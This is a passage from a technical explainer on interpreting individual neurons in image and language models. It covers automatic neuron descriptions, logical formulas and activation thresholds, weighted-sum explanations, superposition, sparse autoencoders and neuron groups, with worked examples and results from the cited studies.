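Within this group, descriptions with higher simulation scores did no better on the stricter test (the correlation was −0.1), so a score of 0.9 is no reason to trust a description more than one with 0.8. This doesn't make simulation scores useless, because all 300 neurons scored between 0.8 and 1, and a wider range might show a clearer relationship.

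Coverage of 0.50 is still much higher than the average of 0.15 for three-concept formulas in a ResNet-18. But the comparison is biased in favor of the natural-language descriptions, because Huang and colleagues tested a small group of neurons chosen for high scores, while the ResNet-18 average includes every neuron in the layer. They also counted any activation above zero as firing.

In a second experiment, Huang and colleagues tested whether the descriptions can be used to find neurons that the model uses. In prompts such as "The year after 2023 is", they replaced some neurons' activations with the values from a prompt about another year and checked whether the answer changed to match. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their GPT-4 descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant words worked much better, so the layers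 contained useful neurons that could not be found from their descriptions.

### Half a million neurons

Later work improved the descriptions and made them much cheaper. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) described all 458,752 neurons of this type in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, for under five cents each. Their research organisation, Transluce, released all the descriptions.

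The main improvement is to write many descriptions and keep the best. A fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini writes 25 candidates for each end of a neuron's range, and a smaller model trained as a simulator scores them. Five early attempts for one neuron included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. The neuron seems to respond to spelling, which none of Mu and Andreas's concepts for sentence pairs could express.

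The best of 25 descriptions could score highest by luck, as can the best formula in a search. To check this, Choi and colleagues scored the winning descriptions for 100 random neurons on new passages, and the scores differed from the originals by only 0.04 on average.

They also compared these 100 descriptions with ones written by a person. The result depends heavily on who reads them:

| Simulator | Automatic descriptions | Human descriptions |
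|---|---|---|
| Trained on automatic descriptions | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| General-purpose model, prompted | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The automatic descriptions do better in both rows, but the comparison was uneven. The human expert, one of the study's authors, wrote roughly three descriptions per neuron and could revise them after seeing the score, while the automatic method had 25 attempts. The result is good evidence that automatic descriptions can match those of a person with a few minutes to spend on each neuron, but weaker evidence of what a person could achieve with more time.

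Changing the simulator lowers the automatic score by 0.23, while changing the writer lowers it by 0.06 at most. Some of the 0.23 drop is expected, since training makes the first simulator better at predicting activations. But Choi and colleagues acknowledge that this simulator may also have learned links between wording and activations that people wouldn't recognise. A description could then score well even if a human reader would learn little from it.

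Their test still concentrates on strong activations, with 20 top passages for every five random ones. Even on this favourable sample, a score of 0.61 corresponds to only 37% of the variance. They also found "bible" neurons that fire on text unrelated to the Bible. After using the descriptions, they concluded that scoring should also include related cases where the neuron should not fire.

### Several descriptions for one neuron

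Several phrases together may describe a neuron that no single phrase fits. Choi and colleagues write separate descriptions for a neuron's most positive and most negative activations. One neuron's activation is lowest in text about places around Seattle and Portland, and highest in phrases such as "east coast" and "eastern sierra". This seems to be a contrast between west and east, and either description alone would miss half of it.

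La Rosa and Gilpin's concept lists allow something similar for images. For neuron 19 of the bird classifier, one list produces a formula about species and colours, and another produces a formula about parts of a bird. The combined search is limited to three concepts, so it leaves out others that match the neuron less well or add little to the score.

*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) combines concepts by adding them up. An explanation has the form

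$$w_1 \times \text{dog} + w_2 \times \text{pet},$$

where each weight gives the strength of a concept's contribution. The sum predicts an activation directly, so it can describe a neuron that fires for pets in general and more strongly for dogs. With a cutoff on the total, it can also express the "at least two of A, B and C" rule, which no chain can match.

Several descriptions of a neuron should be scored together, because adding one can raise coverage without improving the explanation. In the extreme case, a list with one description for each passage that activates the neuron would have full coverage but no explanatory value. Measuring detection accuracy reveals some of these useless descriptions, and testing on new passages reveals the rest.

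### The price of free wording

A language model can describe far more than a vocabulary annotated in advance, including spelling patterns, topics and grammatical patterns that no one would think to annotate. It can also do this cheaply. The research group EleutherAI estimates that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 (directions found by a sparse autoencoder) would cost about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

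But a phrase doesn't come with a mask. Anyone who computes "water AND NOT blue" on a given labelled dataset will get the same pixels, but someone has to decide where a worded description is true. Huang and colleagues show how uncertain that decision can be. GPT-4 described one neuron as responding to "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron ignores question marks, the description is exactly right if "specifically" limits the claim to periods, and too broad if periods are just an example. More than 30% of the GPT-2 descriptions contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which could include cheese, pasta or neither.

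Vague wording makes a failed prediction easy to excuse, because a generous reader can usually find some relation between the description and whatever made the neuron fire. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language or another formal notation. That would restore fixed meanings, but also some of the restrictions that free text avoids.

Open-vocabulary formulas are a workable compromise for images. Their logic is exact, and anyone with the same segmentation model can reproduce their masks, although the meaning of "CD player" still depends on what that model labels as one. For text, a researcher could use a language model to propose a description, then fix its meaning by publishing a list of matching examples and near misses before checking the neuron's responses to them. For "days of the week", the list would include all seven days, with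 months and dates as near misses. If the neuron fired for Wednesday but not Thursday, the description would fail the test, however plausible it sounded.

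## What is lost by treating a neuron as on or off?

Whether a neuron counts as on depends on the threshold. If its activation is 5 for Wednesday and 3 for Thursday, a threshold of 4 labels it on for Wednesday and off for Thursday, even though the two activations differ only in degree. Later layers receive the activation itself. In a ResNet, the final step averages each channel's activations over the image and multiplies the average by one weight per answer, so an activation of 5 affects the answer more than an activation of 3.

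### Moving the threshold

Take an invented neuron whose activation is 3 if an image shows snow, plus 2 if it shows a dog, plus 1 if it shows a tree. An image with all three gets 6, and an image with only a dog and a tree gets 3. The formula that matches the neuron depends on the threshold:

| Neuron counts as on at | Formula that matches exactly |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | snow OR dog OR tree |
| 2 or more | snow OR dog |
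| 3 or more | (dog AND tree) OR snow |
| 4 or more | (dog OR tree) AND snow |
| 5 or more | snow AND dog |
| 6 | snow AND dog AND tree |

Each of the six formulas has an IoU of 1 at its own threshold, and all six describe the same neuron. A researcher would report a detector for dogs in the snow if the threshold were 5 and a neuron for snow or dogs if it were 2, and would not mention trees in either case.

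Researchers set the cutoff for treating a neuron as on at very different levels. Network Dissection counts only the top 0.5% of a neuron's activations as on. *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) tries several cutoffs, including zero, 50% of the neuron's maximum activation and 80% of it.

The choice of cutoff also affects the labels of real neurons. As La Rosa and colleagues widened the range from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%, the formulas they found for 100 neurons included colours more often and objects less often. A wider range produces larger masks, which favour larger concepts, but colours and objects cover similar areas on average, so size alone doesn't explain this shift.

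*CLIP-Dissect* (2022) reports a similar change for the most interpretable neurons in two image classifiers. Its labels fit the top 0.1% of images well, but the top 1% and 5% start to include images that are only slightly related to the label. This is partly because the probing dataset has too few images of each concept to fill these larger sets.

### One formula for each range

La Rosa and colleagues' method, Clustered Compositional Explanations, avoids choosing a single threshold:

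1. Collect all of a neuron's non-zero activations over the probing dataset.
2. Sort them into five groups of similar values with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. Each group covers a range, from its lowest value to its highest.
3. For each range, make a mask that is on where the activation falls inside the range and off where it is lower or higher.
4. Use beam search to find the formula of up to three concepts that best matches each mask.

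They clustered the activations instead of splitting them evenly because fixed percentiles could divide the activations for one concept between two ranges. With more than five clusters, the search mostly repeated the same formulas. To make five searches per neuron practical, they first estimate each candidate formula's best possible IoU from the sizes and positions of its masks. This cuts exact IoU calculations per search from about 40,000 to 129, and the time from over an hour to under two minutes.

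The table gives their results for the last layer of a ResNet-18. The last column comes from a random sample of 128 neurons.

| Activation range | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy | Neurons with a default label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0% |

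The average IoU over the five ranges is 0.15, nearly twice the 0.08 that one formula scores on the top 0.5% of activations. But most of the improvement comes from the two lowest ranges, and the other three average only 0.10.

### The emptiest formulas score best

In the lowest range, the formulas are mostly unions of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and a few of them recur across the whole layer. A formula that fits nearly every neuron gives little information about any one of them. To find out where these formulas come from, La Rosa and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks, whose weights are still random, and every range got a formula of this kind. They call these formulas default labels, and call an activation range with such a label unspecialised.

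The first row of the table looks much like chance. If the lowest range takes in 34% of all pixels and the colours in the formula cover 54%, a formula unrelated to the neuron would have exactly the coverage and accuracy in that row, and an IoU of 0.26.

DenseNet-161 is a useful check because the layer La Rosa and colleagues studied has no ReLU. Its activations can be negative, so values near zero fall in the middle range instead of the lowest. The default labels shift too, appearing for 95% of neurons in the middle range and 5% in the lowest. The middle range also ties for the highest IoU, at 0.26. In both networks, then, the search scores best on activations near zero, where its formulas are least informative.

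A neuron with random weights still computes something from the image, and it may well respond to dark or blue patches, so a default label could be true of a neuron. But the control shows that a network can get default labels without any training, so such a label is not evidence that the network learned anything.

The same control is useful for other methods. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proposes as a general standard that an interpretability tool should work much better on a trained language model than on one with random weights. Some tools do not meet this standard, as *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports for transformers, the type of network behind most language models. For formulas, the simplest safeguard would be to publish the untrained network's IoU for each range next to the trained network's.

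### From general to specific

In the ResNet, formulas tend to become more specific at higher activation ranges, moving from general concepts such as buildings and sky to particular objects. Neuron 455, for example, fires for streets in increasingly specific contexts. La Rosa and colleagues call this progressive specialisation. They also find that lower activations cover the surroundings of the objects that higher activations cover.

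The spatial pattern may be an artifact of interpolation. Stretching and interpolating the activation map surrounds any strong response with every value between it and zero. A neuron that responds only to cars would then have a ring of intermediate activations on the road around each car, and the search might label that range "road". Scoring the formulas on the original grid would show how much of the pattern remains without interpolation.

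For other neurons, the concepts in different activation ranges have little in common. Neuron 368 fires for windmills, closets and amusement parks, each at a different activation level. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 neurons by hand and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over all ranges, compared with the 31% that Mu and Andreas found for the highest activations. They warn that the judgement is subjective and the figure only indicative.

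The jump from 31% to 85% also reflects a stricter test, because one unrelated concept in any of the five ranges is now enough to fail a neuron. If each range independently had a 31% chance of failing, the share of neurons with at least one failure would be

$$1 - 0.69^5 = 0.84.$$

Ranges of the same neuron are unlikely to be independent, and the judges also compared concepts across ranges, so this is only a rough guide. But the 85% could arise even if the lower activations were no more mixed than the top ones.

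### Adding up concepts

Five formulas of three concepts each are a lot to read, and they still treat all activations within a range as equal. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, by Oikarinen and Weng, proposes weighted sums that predict the activation's exact value. Each concept adds its weight multiplied by the probability that the image shows the concept. For the invented neuron, the explanation 3 × snow + 2 × dog + 1 × tree predicts every activation from 0 to 6 exactly.

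No single formula can reproduce the activation, because a formula has only two values. If all eight combinations of snow, dog and tree are equally common, the best formulas, "(dog AND tree) OR snow" and "(dog OR tree) AND snow", each account for 69% of the variance in the activation. The six formulas in the threshold table together do reproduce it, since the number of true formulas always equals the activation. But they mention the concepts 16 times in total, while the sum needs three concepts and three weights.

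Sums have the opposite weakness. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4 when an image shows a dog in the snow and 0 otherwise. The formula "snow AND dog" describes exactly when it fires, but a sum that gives 0 for a dog alone and 0 for snow alone must also give 0 for both. If the four combinations of dog and snow are equally common, the best sum plus a constant explains two-thirds of the variance. Adding a cutoff would fix this, as it does for the "at least two of three" rule.

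To find the weights for a real neuron, Oikarinen and Weng take these steps:

1. Estimate each concept's probability for every image. One version of the method uses the dataset's class labels and broader categories. The other uses SigLIP, a vision-language model that estimates how well a phrase fits an image.
2. On 70% of the images, choose weights that make the squared prediction errors small, with a penalty on large weights that pushes most of them to zero.
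3. Build a short explanation one concept at a time. In each round, try ten of the concepts with the largest weights, refit the sum with each one, and keep the concept that helps most.
4. Stop at ten concepts, or when no concept raises the correlation with the real activations by more than 0.02 on another 10% of the images.
5. Score the result on the remaining 20%.

Explaining each neuron takes about four seconds, and the explanations for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet average between four and five concepts. In that network, neuron 136 activates most strongly on snow and skiing and less strongly on dog-like animals, but labels based on the top activations mention only the snow.

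### How well do the sums predict?

Oikarinen and Weng score explanations with a simulation test like the one that Bills, Cammarata and colleagues used on GPT-2. Their simulator, a second SigLIP model, estimates whether each concept is present in each of 10,000 unseen images and uses those estimates to predict the neuron's average activation on each image.

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) ran the same test on formulas. They computed AND as a product of probabilities, and for explanations by range they predicted the midpoint of each range whose formula was true. The table combines their results with those of Oikarinen and Weng for the last block of the ResNet-50.

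| Explanation | Source of concepts | Number of concepts | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden | 1 | 0.12 |
| Formula for the highest activations | Broden | up to 3 | 0.14 |
| Five formulas, one per range | Broden | up to 15 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | ImageNet classes | 1 | 0.19 |
| INVERT | ImageNet classes | up to 3 | 0.23 |
| Weighted sum | ImageNet classes | 1 | 0.18 |
| Weighted sum | ImageNet classes | 4.4 on average | 0.29 |
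| Weighted sum | SigLIP, 8,438 concepts | 4.7 on average | 0.38 |

The first three rows are at a disadvantage because Broden lacks the animal species that this network distinguishes. They can still be compared with each other, and five formulas predict the activations barely better than one. This fits the finding that the formulas for the lowest activations are mostly empty, but the crude method of predicting the midpoint of a range may also contribute.

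The fairest comparison between formulas and sums is INVERT against the weighted sum with class labels. With one concept, they perform about equally. When they can combine concepts, the sum's correlation rises by 0.11 and the formula's by 0.05. The sum has some advantages, though. It uses more concepts on average, and it is fitted to reduce squared error, which is close to maximising the correlation that the test measures, whereas INVERT ranks formulas by AUC.

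The 0.38 may also be slightly too high, because related models wrote and simulated those explanations. With a simulator from the older CLIP family, it drops to 0.30 and the sum based on class labels drops from 0.29 to 0.25, so the order stays the same.

Oikarinen and colleagues then replaced the simulator with people, who marked which images showed a concept. They tested 100 neurons in each of two networks, with one concept per explanation. The concepts chosen by the SigLIP version of the weighted-sum method had an average correlation of 0.19 with the activations, compared with 0.16 for CLIP-Dissect and about 0.12 for INVERT and two methods based on language models. Adding concepts together can't explain the lead, because each explanation had only one. Oikarinen and colleagues think the method does well because it is the only one of the five that fits the whole range of activations.

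Dropping the on/off mask recovers information that formulas lose, but most of the activation remains unpredicted, since a correlation of 0.38 corresponds to only about 14% of the variance. Oikarinen and Weng suggest that the problem could lie in the neurons, the explanations or the simulator, and they believe a large part of it is that many neurons have no simple explanation.

### Are low activations noise?

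Treating a neuron as on only at its highest activations leaves its lower activations unexplained, even though they also affect the network's output. La Rosa and colleagues tested the effect of each of five activation ranges by masking them one at a time and counting how often the network's prediction changed. Masking the lowest range changed 9.7% of predictions, and masking each of the others changed between 11.6% and 13.8%. Masking only the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9%. But the lower ranges probably include far more pixels, so a single high activation is likely to matter much more than a single low one.

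Oikarinen and Weng measured this more directly by setting the ResNet-50's neurons to zero one at a time. For every image, they recorded how much the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of how badly it predicts the right answer) changed. They then ranked the images by the neuron's activation and added up the sizes of these changes.

| Images with the highest activations | Share of the neuron's total effect, all layers | Share in the last block |
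|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| Top 2% | 10% | 14% |
| Top 10% | 31% | 39% |
| Top 50% | 77% | 85% |

CLIP-Dissect's explanations cover only the top 0.2% of images, so they leave out more than 98% of the neuron's effect. Oikarinen and Weng describe the effect as spread quite evenly over all inputs, but this is too strong, because images in the top 0.2% have nearly eight times the average effect and the lower half of the images accounts for only 23% of the total.

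Neither experiment proves that low activations carry information. Noise that reaches the final layer also changes predictions. Oikarinen and Weng added up the sizes of the changes and ignored their signs, so a change that hurt the network counted as much as one that helped it. A fairer test would keep the signs and check whether low activations improve the network's answers on average.

Language models provide better evidence of signal. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, studied models that sort texts into categories, such as business, sports or technology news. For each neuron and category, they marked out the range of activations within 2.5 standard deviations of the average. They then set activations to zero either everywhere or only inside one category's range, and measured accuracy on that category and on the others.

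| Model, news categories | Masking | Accuracy lost on target category | Accuracy lost on other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Whole neurons | 87 points | 16 points |
| GPT-2 | One range | 85 points | 6 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Whole neurons | 93 points | 66 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | One range | 94 points | 48 points |

Masking a range of activations damages the target category almost as much as masking whole neurons, and damages the other categories less. So the level of activation carries information about the category that an on/off mask would discard. But Llama still loses about half of its accuracy on the other categories, so their activations must often fall within the same range. Some reduction in damage to the other categories is also expected simply because masking a range alters fewer activations.

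*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a unit in a small language model that takes one value outside any list, another inside a list, and a third inside a nested list. A formula with a single threshold would have to merge two of these cases. The paper argues that a full explanation must either account for how strongly a unit activates or claim that the strength doesn't matter. The second claim can be tested by replacing the unit's output with a step function and measuring how much worse the model performs.

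Another approach is to build units that can only be on or off. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) does this with sparse autoencoders, separately trained networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions, called features. It forces every feature to be 0 or 1. This made the features easier to interpret, but they reproduced the layer's activations less accurately, and more of them fired very often and could not be interpreted. After Quirke and colleagues adjusted the interpretability scores for how often features fire, ordinary graded features scored slightly better than the binary ones. The researchers suggest that some mixing of meanings may be impossible to remove from neural activations.

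## Is a single neuron the wrong thing to describe?

Formulas, phrases and weighted sums all describe one neuron at a time. But a network can store a concept as a pattern across several neurons, as Mu and Andreas point out. Researchers call such a pattern a direction. A direction has one weight per neuron, and its activation is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 on itself and 0 on every other neuron.

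### Three features in two neurons

In an invented example, a layer has only two neurons, but the network needs to represent whether an image shows a cat, a bus or a lamp. A cat adds 1 to both activations. A bus subtracts 2 from neuron 1 and adds 1 to neuron 2. A lamp adds 1 to neuron 1 and subtracts 2 from neuron 2. The last three columns of the table are directions.

| Image shows | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Cat: n1 + n2 | Bus: n2 − 2 × n1 | Lamp: n1 − 2 × n2 |
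|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| bus | −2 | 1 | −1 | 5 | −4 |
| lamp | 1 | −2 | −1 | −4 | 5 |
| cat and bus | −1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | −5 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If any activation above zero counts as firing, neuron 1 fires for cats and lamps, and neuron 2 fires for cats and buses. Both neurons look like mixtures of unrelated things. But the projection onto each feature's direction is positive only when that feature is present, so later layers can still distinguish the three features.

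This is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. The features interfere with each other. When two features are present, the directions still give the right answer, but when all three are present, the activations cancel out and are the same as for an empty image. Superposition therefore works best for features that rarely occur together.

Neuron 1 fires exactly when "(cat OR lamp) AND NOT bus" is true, so the formula's IoU is 1. The formula has the same shape as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", but it doesn't show that the layer represents cats and lamps separately. If a layer stored thousands of features in a few hundred neurons, each neuron would respond to many of them, and a three-concept formula would cover only a small part of its firing. Superposition could therefore produce both low IoU scores and readable formulas that list unrelated concepts.

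### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Researchers observe polysemanticity in single neurons. Superposition, a hypothesis about a whole layer, is one of several possible explanations for it.

The features may not line up with the neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and two features, where a cat sets the activations to (1, 1) and a bus sets them to (1, −1). Neuron 1 fires for both, although the layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. The sum of the activations identifies the cat, and their difference identifies the bus.

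Training can also favour a mixed neuron directly. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give an example with a single on/off neuron and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different word. The network's loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability it gives to the right word. If the neuron fires only for A, the network is certain in that case but has to guess among three words in the others, so the loss is

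$$\tfrac{1}{4}\ln 1 + \tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82.$$

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the network always splits its prediction evenly between two words, so the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. The mixed neuron gives a lower loss, even though the network does not distinguish A from B and no direction can separate them.

The neuron may instead detect one thing that isn't on the concept list, as with the vertical rails. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) cites an argument by Cammarata that much apparent polysemanticity is roughly like this, with neurons generalising across related patterns.

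These causes need different remedies. If the features are only misaligned with the neurons, a new set of directions, with no more directions than neurons, will separate them. If the features are in superposition, separating them takes more directions than there are neurons. If the vocabulary used to describe the neurons lacks a concept, the remedy is a better vocabulary.

### Fewer directions than neurons

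Principal component analysis is the standard way to replace neurons with other directions. It finds the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, compared these components with the neurons of AlexNet, using the network's activations on ImageNet photographs.

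In the first fully connected layer, the top 42 principal components account for 80% of the variance in the activations, while reaching 80% with individual neurons takes the 2,782 that vary most. Some gap is expected, because no other set of 42 directions can capture more variance than the top 42 principal components. But the size of the gap shows that the neurons' activations are strongly correlated, so describing each neuron separately would repeat much of the same information.

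Dey and colleagues also removed directions one after another and found that, in most layers, removing the highest-variance components lowered the network's accuracy more than removing the highest-variance neurons. This too is partly built into the comparison, because removing a component removes more of the variance. In their user study, which is more independent evidence, people on average found pictures of the components easier to interpret than pictures of the neurons in every layer.

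These results come from one old network, and they compare only the most important components with the most important neurons. Principal components also can't undo superposition, because there are never more of them than neurons. In the example with the cat, the bus and the lamp, there would be two components for three features.

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) avoided this limit by grouping similar activation patterns and using the centre of each group as a direction. They studied an early layer of a ResNet-50 with 256 neurons, and used an image-similarity model to score how alike each direction's five most activating images were. The new directions scored higher than the neurons. Klindt and colleagues see this as support for superposition, but 128 directions, half the number of neurons, scored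 about as well as 256 or 512. So some directions are clearer than the neurons, but the result doesn't establish that the layer has more features than neurons.

### Which neurons carry a concept?

A formula search starts with a neuron and looks for concepts. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started with a concept instead, such as "this text is Python code", and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect it from the activations of at most $k$ neurons in a layer. If the probe works well with $k = 1$, one neuron tracks the concept closely, but if it needs a larger $k$, the information is spread across several neurons.

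They tested over 100 concepts in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and found both patterns. In the middle layers, some neurons seem to specialise in a single broad property, such as a programming language. In the early layers, many neurons each fire for many unrelated word sequences. For example, no single neuron stands for "social security", but several neurons can identify it together, even though each also fires for many other phrases. Larger models used fewer neurons per concept on average, though this varied a lot between concepts.

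Gurnee and colleagues measure a probe's precision and recall, which for a single neuron are the same as activation coverage and detection accuracy. If a neuron fires for nearly all Python code but also for much else, it may be polysemantic, or it may detect something broader, such as code in general. The two scores don't show which is true, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that nobody can yet prove that a neuron has only one meaning.

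The pattern across layers may differ in image networks. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) measured how clearly the images that most activate a neuron split into groups with different names. In a ResNet-50, later layers scored much higher than earlier ones. But the measure requires groups that people can name, so it could miss early neurons that respond to several textures that have no names.

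### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder looks for more directions than there are neurons, on the assumption that only a few are active at a time. It approximates a layer's activations $\mathbf{x}$ as

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

where $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) traces the idea to neuroscientists who rewrote photographs as sums of a few basic patterns, and found that the patterns resembled what cells in the visual cortex respond to.

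Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on a small language model with one layer of 512 neurons:

1. They ran the language model on text and recorded 8 billion sets of activations.
2. For each set, the autoencoder computes every $f_i$ as a weighted sum of the neurons' activations plus a constant, and replaces negative results with zero.
3. It multiplies each $f_i$ by its direction and adds everything up to reconstruct the activations.
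4. Training adjusts the weights and directions to reduce the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total of the $f_i$.

The penalty makes the answer definite. In the two-neuron example, the activations (1, 1) could come from one cat, or from two cats, a bus and a lamp, because the second cat, the bus and the lamp cancel out. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty is lower for the single cat.

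In their main run, Bricken and colleagues obtained 4,096 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew. One of the model's neurons, by contrast, fires for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Anthropic, which carried out the study, reports that a person who rated features and neurons without knowing which were which scored the features much higher for interpretability. Features also scored higher than neurons on a simulation test like the one for GPT-2.

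Some of this advantage may come from cutting the layer into smaller pieces. There are eight times as many features as neurons, so each feature can cover a narrower range of text and be easier to describe. But a full description of the layer then needs 4,096 phrases instead of 512.

### Features of untrained networks

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* raises a stronger objection by applying the untrained-network control to sparse autoencoders. The researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, using both the normal models and several versions with random weights. They then sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. A language model described each feature, then used the description to try to tell which of the marked words in a text had activated the feature.

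In the largest model, features from the trained and random versions scored about equally well. Scores did fall to roughly chance when the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, so the method can fail.

A random network probably passes on information that is already in the text. Even with random weights, a given word always starts as the same vector, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. The researchers illustrate this with random inputs made from three rare features compressed into two dimensions. A random network preserves much of that structure.

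The features still differed in kind. In the random models, they mostly fired for one or a few particular words at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers fired for a wider range of words, which suggests that they track something more abstract. The scores also distinguished trained from random networks in some cases, including small models, the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues, and networks trained on chess games.

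So the higher ratings for features are good evidence that features are easier to describe than neurons, but weak evidence that the network learned or uses those features. A feature for the word "the" and a feature that took training to develop can both get high interpretability scores, because both are easy to describe.

### Are neurons better than their reputation?

Recent work on language models has renewed the case for using neurons as the unit of description. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the smallest set of neurons that lets Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The parents are". The method kept the activations of the chosen neurons and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve almost all of the model's preference for the right form,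 a set as small as the smallest found using sparse autoencoder features.

Earlier comparisons used a transformer layer's output, which mixes its neurons' activations together. Arora and colleagues think this made neurons look worse. Using the activations themselves made the sets of neurons about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's importance closed the remaining gap.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many of the features transcoders learn are close copies of neurons. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. They called a feature a neuron feature if it reads from and writes to nearly the same directions as one neuron. Across 13 transcoders, neuron features often made up around half or more of all feature activations in late layers, but far less in early ones.

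A neuron feature typically fires about a third as often as its neuron, so it covers only part of what the neuron does. This fits Shabalin and Piotrowski's finding that neurons are about as easy to interpret as learned features at their highest activations, but harder across their full range. A short description may therefore be justified for a neuron's highest activations even when it isn't justified for the rest of its range.

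Neurons were clearly worse than features at detecting particular phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose the best feature and the best neuron for each of 1,500 two-word phrases, then looked at the text that activated each one most. In that text, the feature fired on the right phrase 75.6% of the time, and the neuron almost never did. Yet the neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, another case of a high AUC despite a poor match for a rare concept.

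They also trained transcoders several times from different random starting points. Neuron features made up 78% of the features that reappeared in another run when the dictionary had 32,000 features, and 48% when it had a million. These figures undercut their broader claim that only neuron features recur. Instability is still a concern, however. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that even when two runs learn similar directions, the features active on a given input often differ.

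### Small groups of neurons

Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons that a model repeatedly uses together. For each of 10 million prompts, they estimated which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B mattered most to the next word, then linked neurons that appeared together unusually often. This gave thousands of candidate groups, which they tested on new prompts.

One group of six neurons makes the model continue "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. The six are spread over six layers, which contain 86,016 neurons in total. Removing the group changed the probability of the model's most likely next word by an average of 0.42, from a starting average of 0.57. Keeping the group and removing every other neuron in those layers, apart from four that are nearly always important, changed it by only 0.08.

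Removing any one of the six neurons had almost no effect, so they seem to be redundant. A description of one of them might be accurate and still miss that the group produces the behaviour together.

Groups like this explained at least one layer's contribution for 10.3% of new prompts, and the contributions of at least twelve layers for 3.3%. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the search may have missed some groups, and that some of the model's computations may not rely on small sets of neurons.

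None of this contradicts the finding that short formulas explain individual neurons poorly. A neuron can fire for many unrelated things across a dataset and still have one clear role on sentences about verbs. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* points out that researchers use several tests for whether a unit has a single meaning. Some require a short description and others a single causal role, and a unit can pass one test and fail another.

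### Logical rules made of features

Formulas can also do the reverse and describe a concept in terms of features. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) joined sparse autoencoder features with AND and measured how well the combination picked out a labelled concept. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, the best single feature in one autoencoder had an F1 score of 0.446 (an IoU of about 0.29), and five features together reached 0.768 (an IoU of about 0.62). A feature that fires for many other things can still help in such a formula by ruling out images that the other features let through.

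Zhang and colleagues also tested whether combinations of features have meanings of their own. In the language model Gemma 2 2B, they paired features and looked for a rule that described the words on which both fire. They found one with an F1 above 0.7 for 31% of the pairs. For example, one feature fires for forms of "add" and another for verbs about sorting, and both fire on words such as "add", "insert" and "delete". Only 1% to 4% of the combinations joined with AND NOT had a good rule.

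Features don't match human concepts neatly either. For each letter, Zhang and colleagues took the most specific feature that fires on at least 70% of the words starting with that letter. That feature closely matched the letter in only 5% of cases. The feature for "b" also fires on "getBean" and "listBox", so it may detect a "b" near the start of any part of a word. Replacing neurons with features therefore doesn't remove the vocabulary problem.

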